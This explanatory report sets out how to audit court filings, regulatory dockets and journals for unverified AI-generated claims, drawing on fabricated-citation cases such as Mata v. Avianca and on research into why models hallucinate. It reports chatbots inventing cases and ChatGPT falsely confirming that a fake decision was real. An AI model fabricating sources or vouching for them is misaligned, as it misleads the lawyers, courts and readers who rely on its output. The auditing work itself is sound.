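# Auditing official records after the fact for unverified AI-originated claims

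## What a retrospective audit looks for

A retrospective audit searches documents that an institution has already accepted into its records for unverified AI-originated claims. These are statements, citations or quotations that a generative AI system produced and nobody checked. Courts, government agencies and scientific journals all hold documents that contain them. The most recognisable error is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, study or document that does not exist. The first high-profile example in the American federal courts came in 2023, in the personal-injury suit *Mata v. Avianca*.

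Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that sets a two-year limit on such claims. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a response citing decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had supposedly paused that limit. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), by the district judge P. Kevin Castel, describes how they got those decisions. Steven Schwartz, who wrote the response, had found nothing in his firm's research service, which gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used the chatbot ChatGPT. He first asked for an argument and got one without any case law. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases" and received descriptions of decisions that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, read the document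 for style and signed it under penalty of perjury.

Avianca's lawyers replied two weeks later that they could not locate most of the cases, and listed seven of them. The court could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. He filed eight, some only as excerpts. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. That court's clerk confirmed that the ruling was not authentic and that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in 2010. The ruling's docket number belonged to an unrelated case, and its volume and page number led to another. The plaintiff's lawyers eventually acknowledged that ChatGPT had generated six of the decisions.

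In June 2023 Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they kept defending the cases after others had questioned them. He imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as the author of an opinion. Nobody had asked to withdraw the March filing. The sanctions order reproduces the fake *Varghese* opinion as an appendix, so an auditor who searches the docket for that name will find both the filing that relied on the opinion and the order that identified it as fake.

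### Why language models invent citations

A language model trained on a large body of text learns what such text usually looks like. A legal citation has a regular form, with two parties, a volume, a page, a court and a year, but the page on which a particular decision begins follows no pattern. A model can learn the form from any sample of citations, but it can get the page right only if it has retained that one fact.

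Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give this a mathematical form. They compare producing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that a model's error rate in the first is tied to its error rate in the second:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is how often the same model would misclassify a statement if used to judge validity. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which is small after the first stage of training. For arbitrary facts, there are far more wrong statements than right ones and no pattern to separate them, so the lower bound on err is substantial. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of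 birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Citations to obscure cases are much the same kind of fact.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that abstains. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about training on human ratings, which can reward confident, well-formed answers. Asking the chatbot whether its own citation is genuine does not verify it. When Schwartz did so, ChatGPT answered that *Varghese* was real and that he could find it on commercial legal databases.

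*GhostCite* (2026) compared the references that models gave in repeated runs. Real references were fairly stable, scoring up to 0.58 on its measure, and the most repeated were famous papers. Invented references scored no more than 0.23. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues gave models passages with a reference removed, including 50 whose published reference was fabricated. The models rarely reproduced the published fabrication. When they invented a reference, it was usually new, so a list of known fakes will not help an auditor much in finding others.

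Fabrication rates vary widely between models. In the same experiment, run without web search, the share of fabricated answers ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the requests, to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B. Among the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. In a study of legal citations, *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive versions of free ChatGPT. About a quarter of the citations from the early versions were false, compared with 1.23% from the best version of mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1. The strongest current models can answer questions in some fields well. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.4 out of 10 on questions of Thai law from memory alone, while most models with downloadable weights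 were guessing. An archive built up since 2023 holds the output of many such systems, used with and without search tools, so an auditor cannot work out its error rate from any one model's score.

This matters to an archive because nothing tests each citation at filing. In *Mata* the only safeguard at that point was LoDuca's signature. The signer certifies having made a reasonable inquiry, but the filing goes onto the docket whether or not that is true. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring filers to certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, then decided that existing rules were enough, as Chief Judge Elrod recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026). That certificate would still have relied on the filer's word. When filers skip the check, Liu and colleagues observe, the work passes to opponents, law clerks and judges. If they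 also miss a false citation, it stays in the record.

### False claims and AI claims

An auditor can ask whether a claim in an archive is false or unsupported and, separately, whether an AI system produced it. In *Mata* the answer to both was yes, but AI systems can also produce accurate, supported claims, and people can write false or unsupported ones without AI.

Scholars were citing a non-existent paper long before ChatGPT. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) traced the paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", attributed to Van der Geer and two co-authors, to Elsevier. The publisher had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. A database search in October 2017 found 398 citations of it. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, whose authors had probably filled in a template and forgotten to delete the example. But when Harzing examined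 12 more-prominent papers, eight cited the phantom in support of an unrelated scientific statement.

False and mistaken citations reached courts before language models were in use. In the English High Court's judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Dame Victoria Sharp recalls a barrister who went to prison for 12 months for causing another person to put a fake authority before a court. AI played no part, and the disciplinary decision against him dates from 2008. Typing errors are more common. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe more than ten that their automated checker found in appeal briefs from before language models were in use, such as "216 F.3d 659" where the lawyer meant volume 276.

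AI also produces plenty of sound citations. Schwartz confirmed that two of the cases ChatGPT gave him existed. In the experiment by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with every checked detail correct in 54.6% of its answers. Topaz and colleagues also cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. An auditor who took such signs as evidence of falsehood would have to suspect most of those papers.

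| | AI produced the claim | AI did not produce the claim |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported | The *Varghese* decision in *Mata* | The Van der Geer paper, left over from a template |
| True and supported | A real paper that a chatbot cites correctly, for something the paper says | A case that a lawyer looked up, read and cited accurately |

Whether a claim in the record needs correcting depends only on whether it is true. The Van der Geer reference misleads readers as much as a reference invented by a chatbot would, so it needs the same correction.

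Disciplinary action also starts from a false statement, but whether AI produced the statement can matter as evidence. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited a housing case, *El Gendi*, that does not exist; the case number she gave belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates. The first judge could not find that AI was to blame, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), but still ordered the legal team to pay costs and referred them to their regulators. In Sharp's court, the barrister denied having used AI. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2025), the court concluded that she had either included fake citations deliberately or used AI and given untruthful evidence about it. Both possibilities met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but the court chose not to bring them.

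The origin of false material matters for discipline because it can help show what the filer believed. Filing false material is contempt only if the filer knew it was false or did not honestly believe it was true. Carelessness is not enough, and a lawyer who trusted a chatbot may only have been careless. Giving a false account of where the material came from is a separate wrong. In *Fletcher*, the court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief, applied the sanctions rules it would have applied without AI, and fined the lawyer $2,500. Judge Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

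Measuring AI's effect on an archive is the one audit purpose that requires considering where errors came from. An auditor can compare the current rate of unmatched or wrong citations with the baseline rate from before generative AI came into wide use, without proving who or what wrote each false citation. Invented cases were very rare in American filings before then, so a rise in them is good evidence of AI. A rise in wrong volume numbers is much weaker evidence, since people have always mistyped those. The comparison also attributes to AI the effects of anything else that changed over the same years, such as the number of filings by people without lawyers.

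### The three archives

Court filings are the easiest of the three to check. Published decisions carry numbers that should lead to a known document, and public indexes list them. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes a free service from Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. She also reports a count of over 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material. A lookup establishes that a case exists, but someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the point. In *Mata*, nearly all the genuine authorities in the filing didn't support the points they were cited for. Filings can be harder to obtain than to check. American federal filings are in one system, PACER, but most cases go through state courts, whose records are scattered.

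Regulatory submissions and government reports are harder to check. A regulatory docket, the file an agency keeps on a proposed rule or an application, may contain letters from the public, company studies, economic models, earlier official reports and links to web pages, and no single index covers them all. An outsider may be unable to find a company's unpublished study even if it is genuine, so a failed search is much weaker evidence of fabrication here than it is for a reported court decision.

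Most journal articles appear in at least one large reference database, and many carry an identifier that should resolve to the article. Topaz and colleagues searched for each title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and reviewed the near matches by hand. Even four databases can miss a genuine work, particularly an older book or a local report. The identifier needs a separate check, since one model gave the exact title of a real heart study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper. Peer reviews of papers are harder to check because they are often confidential, and many consist of opinion with few references. Disputes about reviews are therefore more often about whether AI wrote them.

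### Auditing after the fact and screening at filing

Liu and colleagues propose that courts use automated tools to flag doubtful citations at or before filing. At that stage, the author can still produce the source or remove the citation, and no one has yet relied on it. Screening new filings doesn't help with documents already in the archive, so an audit has to deal with those, often after the author has moved on and other people have relied on the claim. Unlike screening, an audit can also estimate how common the error was in past years.

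An auditor needs to compare a document with its sources as they stood on the document's date, because sources change. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 50.7% cite law that Parliament or another authority has since amended or repealed. In one of these, from 2014, the Supreme Court refused a woman's claim to her dead sister's old-age benefit because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. The 2015 version lists them, so an auditor who compared the decision with today's text would mark a correct statement of law as an error.

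In outline, an audit runs as follows:

1. The auditor writes down what counts as an error and lists the records to which the audit applies. That list is the frame. The auditor also fixes the unit, meaning whether to count documents, citations or single claims.
2. Unless the archive is small enough to check in full, the auditor draws a sample from the frame.
3. A checker, either a person or a program, compares each claim with its source.
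4. The auditor measures how often the checker misses real errors and flags sound claims, and corrects the estimate for both.
5. If the purpose requires it, the auditor weighs the evidence that AI produced the false claims.
6. Where an error turns up, the institution decides whether to open a look-back review of the same author's or office's earlier work.
7. The institution settles what the checking will cost and who will pay, ideally before anyone starts.
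8. Those responsible for the archive correct the record and tell the people who relied on it.

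## Fabricated citations found in court filings

Most known fabricated citations in court filings were found by chance. An opponent or judge looked up a case while working on a dispute, couldn't find it, and asked the lawyer to explain. Sorting these discoveries by who filed the error and who caught it gives an auditor a good idea of what to look for, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many fabricated citations there are.

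### Lawyers in private practice

Large firms have also filed invented cases. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the firm Butler Snow was defending Alabama's former prisons commissioner against a lawsuit by a prisoner. One of its lawyers added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without checking them, and the prisoner's lawyers told the court that the cases did not seem to exist. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The firm commissioned a review of its other filings.

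Opponents are well placed to catch such errors because they have to answer the argument and benefit if it fails. In another federal suit, *Couvrette*, the defendants repeatedly flagged invented authorities in their briefs before the court imposed sanctions, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. But opponents may be making the same mistake, as in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026), where lawyers on both sides had filed false citations.

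Sometimes the opponent has no remaining brief in which to point out errors. The errors in *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit case, were in a reply brief, normally the last brief in an appeal. The judges raised them about three months after the lawyer filed it. She blamed summaries on public legal websites, so the judges checked three of those sites for their summaries of every case she had cited. None contained the false quotations. A simple search for the case name would not have caught some of the other errors. The brief said a real decision had reversed a sanctions award that it had in fact affirmed. It also said nobody had served a formal sanctions motion, although one of the defendants had, and a checker would have needed the case's own docket to catch that.

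Penalties on appeal have since grown. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit imposed punitive sanctions of $15,000 on each lawyer responsible and sent its order to the chief judge to consider discipline. State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the same court removed a lawyer it had appointed to handle a criminal defendant's appeal, who had admitted to drafting the briefs with AI, and refused to pay him for the work. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the state's supreme court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer in November, partly for being dishonest about four invented cases.

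### Government lawyers

The best-documented government case is *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. Derence Fivehouse sued over a change to the medication that the military's health programme covers. *Retired Colonel Catches Trump DoJ Using AI to Deny Veterans Healthcare*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, says he was representing himself. In December 2025 Rudy Renfer, a federal government lawyer with 30 years' experience, filed a brief opposing Fivehouse's request to add material to the record. Fivehouse replied that the brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed the cases it cited. Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers checked the brief and agreed.

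The three appeal decisions that Judge Numbers examined are all real. The brief attributed a sentence about discovery to one decision that does not contain it, and cited the same decision twice more for rulings on extra evidence that the appeal court never made. It cited page 296 of another decision, which ends on page 295. FindLaw reports that the court also found at least two invented quotations from federal regulations. A lookup that only confirmed each case existed would have passed all three. A reader who knew the field might have passed them too, because Judge Numbers found that the brief's legal arguments were valid even though its quotations were not.

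Renfer first told the court that he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, and did not mention AI. Under oath in March 2026, he said that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. Judge Numbers did not believe him because, by his own account, Renfer had discovered the problem more than a week before the deadline. Renfer lost his job, and in May the judge publicly reprimanded him but did not fine him.

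On the day of Renfer's hearing, the same court was much more lenient with a federal public defender who had noticed AI-invented cases in her own sentencing memorandum and reported them unprompted. The court let her file a corrected version.

In November 2026 the Justice Department's internal ethics office disclosed that it had referred two lawyers for possible discipline over their use of AI, as ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reports. Only one had filed false material, and the published description of that lawyer matches Renfer, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026). The other had uploaded protected documents to a public AI program. Adding both findings to a tally of court cases would count Renfer's brief twice and include a leak that involved no false filing.

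Prosecutors have made the same error in criminal cases. In Nevada County, California, a prosecutor's brief cited eight cases, three of them invented. The prosecutor blamed "scrivener's errors" (copying mistakes), and the dispute reached the state's supreme court as *Kjoller v. Superior Court*, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. In England, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian traced the precedent to an AI answer in an internet search, in a report reproduced in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

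AI-originated claims can also enter court records as evidence. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) recounts an assault case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Such a statement contains no citation to look up, so a checker would have to compare it with the interviews.

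### Judges' own orders

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. His order named parties who were not in the suit and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, the judges explained that an intern of Neals's had used ChatGPT and a law clerk of Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both drafts had gone onto the docket before the usual review.

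Fabricated citations can also end up in court orders, because American trial judges often sign orders that the winning side has drafted. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled a divorce order that relied on two non-existent cases, which the wife had pointed out in her appeal. The court fined the husband's lawyer, who had apparently drafted the order, $2,500. An audit limited to the parties' filings would miss orders like this, even though other people are more likely to rely on an order than on a brief.

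### How many cases are known

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, and judges now cite it. To qualify, a decision must discuss the use of AI in more than a passing reference and find or imply that a party relied on invented material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some judicial decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. He warns that the database does not cover every fake citation.

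Some entries in Charlotin's database involve no fabricated citation. In a New York trust dispute, an expert used Copilot to check his damages calculation and could not explain how the tool worked. In an English employment case, a claimant offered a conversation with ChatGPT as evidence. The database also still includes a case involving the insurer Liberty Mutual, although the court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that a person, not AI, had made the errors. An auditor who wanted a set of confirmed AI fabrications, perhaps to test a checker, would have to read the entries and remove cases like these.

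The database grew from 1,312 cases in May 2026 to more than 2,000 by November. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), an October paper on legal AI, reports 2,203 cases in a public tracker that appears to be the same database, 1,264 of them from 2026.

People without lawyers accounted for about 58% of the American cases. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn analysed the American entries as of October 2025 and found 160 cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers or paralegals.

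*Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports 111 decisions between January 1, 2024 and March 10, 2026 that flagged at least 211 non-existent cases. Macintosh Zheng found the decisions by searching published rulings for phrases that judges tend to write when they cannot verify an authority. The decisions came from 42 courts and tribunals, and 87 involved a self-represented filer. The courts found or presumed that AI was the source in 82 decisions and left the question open in the other 29. The total of 211 is a minimum because in 54 decisions the judge mentioned fictitious cases without identifying them.

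Both men are also developing citation checkers, which gives them an interest in the problem, though anyone can read the decisions they rely on.

Three smaller counts use other rules. According to Bot Mutiny, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales for any problem with AI tools. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes both suspected and confirmed cases. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) counts sanctions and warnings in New York's state courts.

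| Count | Period | Total | Self-represented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin, worldwide | To November 2026 | Over 2,000 decisions | About 58% of American cases in October 2025 |
| Macintosh Zheng, Canada | January 2024 to March 2026 | 111 decisions, at least 211 non-existent cases | 78% |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism, England and Wales | 2026, to November | At least 25 cases | Not reported |
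| Lee, United Kingdom | To October 2026 | 100 confirmed and suspected cases | Not reported |
| Bloomberg Law, New York state courts | Year to February 2026 | At least 13 cases | 6 of the 13 |

The totals cannot be added together. Charlotin's database covers Canada, Britain and New York, so many of the same decisions will appear in it. The units also differ. *Fletcher* counts as one case in the database, though the court listed 21 separate errors in the brief.

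### Why these counts are not a prevalence

Prevalence is the share of documents in an archive that contain the error. To work it out, an auditor needs to know how many documents there are and how many are wrong. Counts of caught cases provide neither. They leave out all the sound filings, and they include a bad one only if somebody noticed the error, a court then wrote about it, and a researcher's search turned up what the court wrote. In symbols:

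C = F × n × w × s

C is the number of cases counted, and F is the number of filings that contain a false citation. Of those filings, n is the share that somebody notices, w is the share of noticed filings that a court describes in a written decision, and s is the share of those decisions that the search finds.

Nobody has measured n, w or s, and plausible guesses give very different totals. If they are 50%, 40% and 80%, the count captures 16% of the bad filings, and Canada's 111 decisions would imply about 700 of them. If they are 20%, 20% and 50%, the count captures 2%, and the same decisions would imply 5,550.

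Whether anyone notices a fabricated citation depends heavily on the opponent. Judge Numbers points out that some judges lack the time to verify every citation, and some clients cannot afford to have a lawyer study each case the other side cites. False quotations from real cases are harder to catch because a simple lookup does not expose them, and Elrod writes that the errors are now often of this kind. If so, readers may be catching a smaller share of the errors than they did in 2023, and the counts would understate the growth of the problem.

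Courts do not always issue a written decision after someone notices an error. Pfefferkorn left out one case because the judges had not yet issued an opinion, although they had questioned a lawyer at a hearing about the invented material in his briefs. The parties may also settle, or the judge may ignore a bad citation. A count of sanctions alone will be even lower, because judges are sometimes lenient. New York's judges have not imposed big fines on people without lawyers, so a list of large fines there would make it look as if only lawyers make these errors.

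Finding these cases depends on the search. A search for the usual phrases about unverifiable authorities would probably miss a decision in which a Canadian judge wrote only that a case "does not assist" the party. Charlotin credits other people who track these cases for many of his entries, so coverage is probably better in places where someone is looking. His list contained no cases involving American prosecutors when Pfefferkorn downloaded it, but within months there were well-publicised ones.

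Trends are hard to interpret for the same reasons. Macintosh Zheng found seven Canadian decisions from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026, a pace of about 125 a year. Pfefferkorn counted 114 American lawyers' cases in Charlotin's database, and four months later, in February 2026, there were 239. Fabricated citations have almost certainly become more common, given how rare they were before. But judges and opponents have also learned to look for them, which alone would raise the counts, and the data don't show how much of the rise is due to each.

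### Who the caught lawyers are

Pfefferkorn's study of the 114 lawyer cases counts only cases that were caught, and such a count is easily mistaken for a rate. She read the court orders, identified the lawyers responsible and looked up the size of their firms. The cases involved 129 firms or public offices, because some had lawyers from more than one. Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 were firms of two to 25 lawyers, so about 90% were small. Two firms had more than a thousand lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35, and the rest fit neither category. She concluded that the typical offender is a small or solo practice using ChatGPT for a plaintiff.

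That is a fair description of the lawyers who were caught, but it doesn't show that lawyers in small firms are more likely to file invented cases, because the study has no figure for how many documents small and large firms file. Suppose small firms and solo lawyers account for 90% of the faulty filings. If they make 60% of all law-firm filings, their error rate is six times that of larger firms. If they make 90%, the rates are equal, and if they make 95%, their rate is less than half that of larger firms.

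Even with those figures, the comparison would be reliable only if errors by small and large firms were equally likely to be discovered, and they may not be. A solo lawyer who sues a large company will often face a large firm with staff to check every citation, but has less time to check the large firm's citations. That would inflate the share of small firms among those caught, and perhaps the share of plaintiffs. Large firms may also make fewer of these errors because they have people to check a brief before it is filed. The 114 cases don't show which explanation matters more.

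Repeat offenders further complicate the figures. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts called out one family lawyer in four cases within 30 days. Those four cases are a good reason for an auditor to check that lawyer's other filings, but they are not four independent signs of trouble in family practice.

The finding about ChatGPT has the same weakness. Only 34 of the 114 cases named a tool, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) likewise reports that most people who filed such errors had used chatbots. But ChatGPT may lead the list because more lawyers use it. Six cases involved Westlaw's tools and three involved LexisNexis's, so an auditor can't assume that a filing is sound because its author used legal software.

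A random sample would avoid most of these problems, because the auditor picks the documents before anyone has noticed an error in them. The audit that Ash (2026) describes may come close to this. *What A Court Doc Audit Reveals About Erroneous Filings* opens with the question of what a careful check of a thousand recent court documents would find, but the answer is behind a paywall. Neither the underlying study nor its sampling method appears to be openly available. No other random-sample audit of court filings seems to have been published, so anyone who wants to know how common fabricated citations are in a particular court will have to measure it.

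## Defining the error and listing the records

The choices an auditor makes before drawing a sample can change the final rate several times over.

### Five types of citation error

Any part of an American case citation can be wrong. In *Vela v. City of Houston*, 276 F.3d 659 (5th Cir. 2001), the decision starts on page 659 of volume 276 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. The brackets give the court and the year. A lawyer relying on a particular passage adds its page number. Liu and colleagues sorted the errors that courts have complained about into five types. All the examples below come from real filings, though the wrong page reference is a human error from before language models were in use.

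| Error type | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A self-represented litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | A database lookup |
| Case name mismatch | A lawyer cited a case called *Tinch* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A lookup that compares the name with the number |
| Wrong page reference | A brief cited page 67 of the Supreme Court's *Benson* decision instead of page 68 | The full text, with official page numbers |
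| Misquotation | A plaintiff quoted a sentence on punishing bad-faith conduct that is not in *Chambers v. NASCO* | The full text |
| Misrepresented source | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on proving the exact content of a defamatory statement, which the decision does not discuss | The full text and a reader who understands the law |

One citation can contain several of these errors, so the auditor should record every type that applies. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer corrected a brief by removing invented quotation marks but left the false legal propositions in place. An auditor looking only for misquotations would pass the corrected brief.

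Misrepresentation is the hardest type to define because lawyers routinely argue about what a decision supports. When a second expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresentations in Liu and colleagues' test set, the two experts agreed on 95% of them. But the researchers had planted those errors by changing what a brief said about a case, and real ones are probably harder to agree on.

The five types leave out some errors that a court may care about. For example, a brief can accurately describe a real decision that a higher court has since overturned. Hicks notes that catching this error requires a citator, a service that tracks whether decisions are still good law. The list also covers only citations to cases, so an auditor who wants to check statutes, evidence or statements about the case's own history has to add them.

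A citation with a real case name but the wrong number is borderline. In October 2025, Judge Michael Simon of the federal court in Oregon called one citation in a trademark suit "totally fake" and another, *Page v. Parsons*, "almost real", ABA Journal reports. A case called *Page v. Parsons* exists, but it is a state appeal, and the brief had cited a federal decision by that name. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of citations produced by language models, counts a real name with a wrong number as fabricated. Its automated checker had trouble applying that rule. It passed 57% of legal citations, compared with 34% of academic ones, probably because a single search tends to confirm that a case name exists without testing the number. A checker has to test every part of the citation that the definition of fabrication mentions.

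### Documents, citations or claims

Suppose a court has 100 briefs containing 1,000 citations, and ten of the citations, spread across four briefs, are false. The error rate is then 4% of briefs or 1% of citations. If the 1,000 citations support 1,250 separate claims, and the ten false ones support 20 of those, the error rate is 1.6% of claims.

An auditor can't convert one rate into another without knowing how the errors cluster. If every citation had an independent 1% chance of being false, a brief with ten citations would have a 9.6% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of containing at least one false citation. The invented court's rate is only 4% because a few filers made all the errors. Real errors cluster too. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references in 50 survey papers on language models and judged 13 of 9,012 to be fabricated, a rate of 0.14%. Those 13 were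 in four of the papers, or 8%.

The best unit depends on what the court wants to do with the result. A clerk who needs to know how many filings need correcting can count briefs. A court planning to check every new citation needs the rate per citation, though very long briefs can dominate that rate. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations. Counting claims best shows how much false law the archive contains, but readers must first agree on where one claim ends and the next begins. Whatever the unit, the auditor needs a rule for repeats, such as counting each cited case once per brief.

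### Which filings the auditor can list

The frame should include every filing of the chosen kind, even those that are hard to obtain or read. The Federal Judicial Center publishes a database of American federal court cases. It doesn't list the briefs in each case, but the docket entries in PACER do. *Pro Se Automation*, a study of people who sue without lawyers, used 46 million of these entries to measure how many motions were filed.

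PACER charges 10 cents a page to read court filings, up to $3 a document, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. The fee will rise to 12 cents a page on January 1, 2027, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Nevada's *Temporary PACER Fee Update* (2026). An outsider would pay $2,500 now for 1,000 briefs of 25 pages each, and $3,000 after the increase.

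Free copies of court filings cover only part of the docket. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed records of about 2.8 million federal civil cases but the text of only 12,842 complaints. Much of that drop was deliberate, because the text analysis covered only self-represented plaintiffs, two kinds of case and more recent years. But it was also limited to complaints available on CourtListener, Free Law Project's free database. The error rate in such a collection may differ from the rate across all of the court's filings. Free copies of state filings are even scarcer, though Hicks writes that CourtListener will soon add filings from courts in five states.

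Sealed filings are another gap because the public cannot read them. A court can let its own staff check them, but an outside auditor has to leave them out and report their number if the docket shows it.

An audit can easily miss scanned pages without anyone noticing. İlter first audited 50 papers from PDF files and extracted no citations from 16 of them. İlter then checked the authors' source files and found that nine of the 13 fabricated references were in papers the first audit had failed to read. Court archives have a similar problem because people without lawyers, who account for most of the known cases of fabricated citations, often file on paper.

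Suppose the invented court also has 25 briefs that exist only as illegible scans, and five of them contain false citations. The true rate is then nine briefs in 125, or 7.2%, but an auditor who dropped the scans would report 4%. Without reading the scans, the auditor can still say that the rate is between 3.2%, if none of the 25 contains a false citation, and 23.2%, if all of them do. That range is so wide that the court should probably pay someone to transcribe the scans.

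The frame must also specify which version of each filing to check. Lawyers sometimes replace a brief after an opponent finds an error, so checking only the latest version would miss those errors. Listing the original and the correction as separate briefs could count the same error twice. The simplest rule is to check the first version filed and record whether a correction followed.

Auditors should check the document itself, because a database's copy of its citations may be wrong. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 computing-education references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the largest group, the reference was correct in the published PDF but garbled in the database.

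### Which years to cover

To calculate a baseline rate, the auditor needs a cut-off date. Cohen-Sasson uses November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and sorts cases by filing date. Sorting by federal fiscal year would group cases from before and after the release, since fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a similar comparison with complaints written before ChatGPT, and Denny and colleagues started their search in 2021.

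The auditor has to check the older filings the same way as the newer ones. A better comparison year may be 2019, because the pandemic disrupted courts in 2020 and 2021.

The people filing have changed too. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the share of federal civil cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT to 16.94% afterwards. Suppose 5% of their filings and 1% of lawyers' filings contain a wrong citation in both periods. The overall rate would rise from 1.45% to 1.68%, even though neither group had become less careful. An auditor should therefore record who filed each document and compare error rates within each group.

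### How to record each check

A failed search doesn't prove that a case is invented. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for 27,949 citations from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and did not find 2,854 of them, about 10%. Almost all of those were probably genuine, because invented cases were so rare then, but an auditor who counted every failed search as a fabrication would have reported an error rate of about 10%.

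Paid databases also have gaps. According to *Missing Decisions* (2021), in most federal appeal circuits at least a quarter of decisions on the merits never reach Westlaw or Lexis, the two main commercial services. Most of the missing decisions are "unpublished", meaning the court did not select them for the official reports, but lawyers may still cite them.

"Does not exist" should therefore require positive evidence, such as a docket number that belongs to another case or confirmation from the clerk of the court named, as in *Mata*. Anything less belongs under "could not be checked". İlter also separates completed searches that found nothing from searches that failed for technical reasons, which the auditor can rerun. Completed searches still need human review. Of the 49 references that İlter's automated search listed as missing or as carrying another work's identifier, only five were fabricated.

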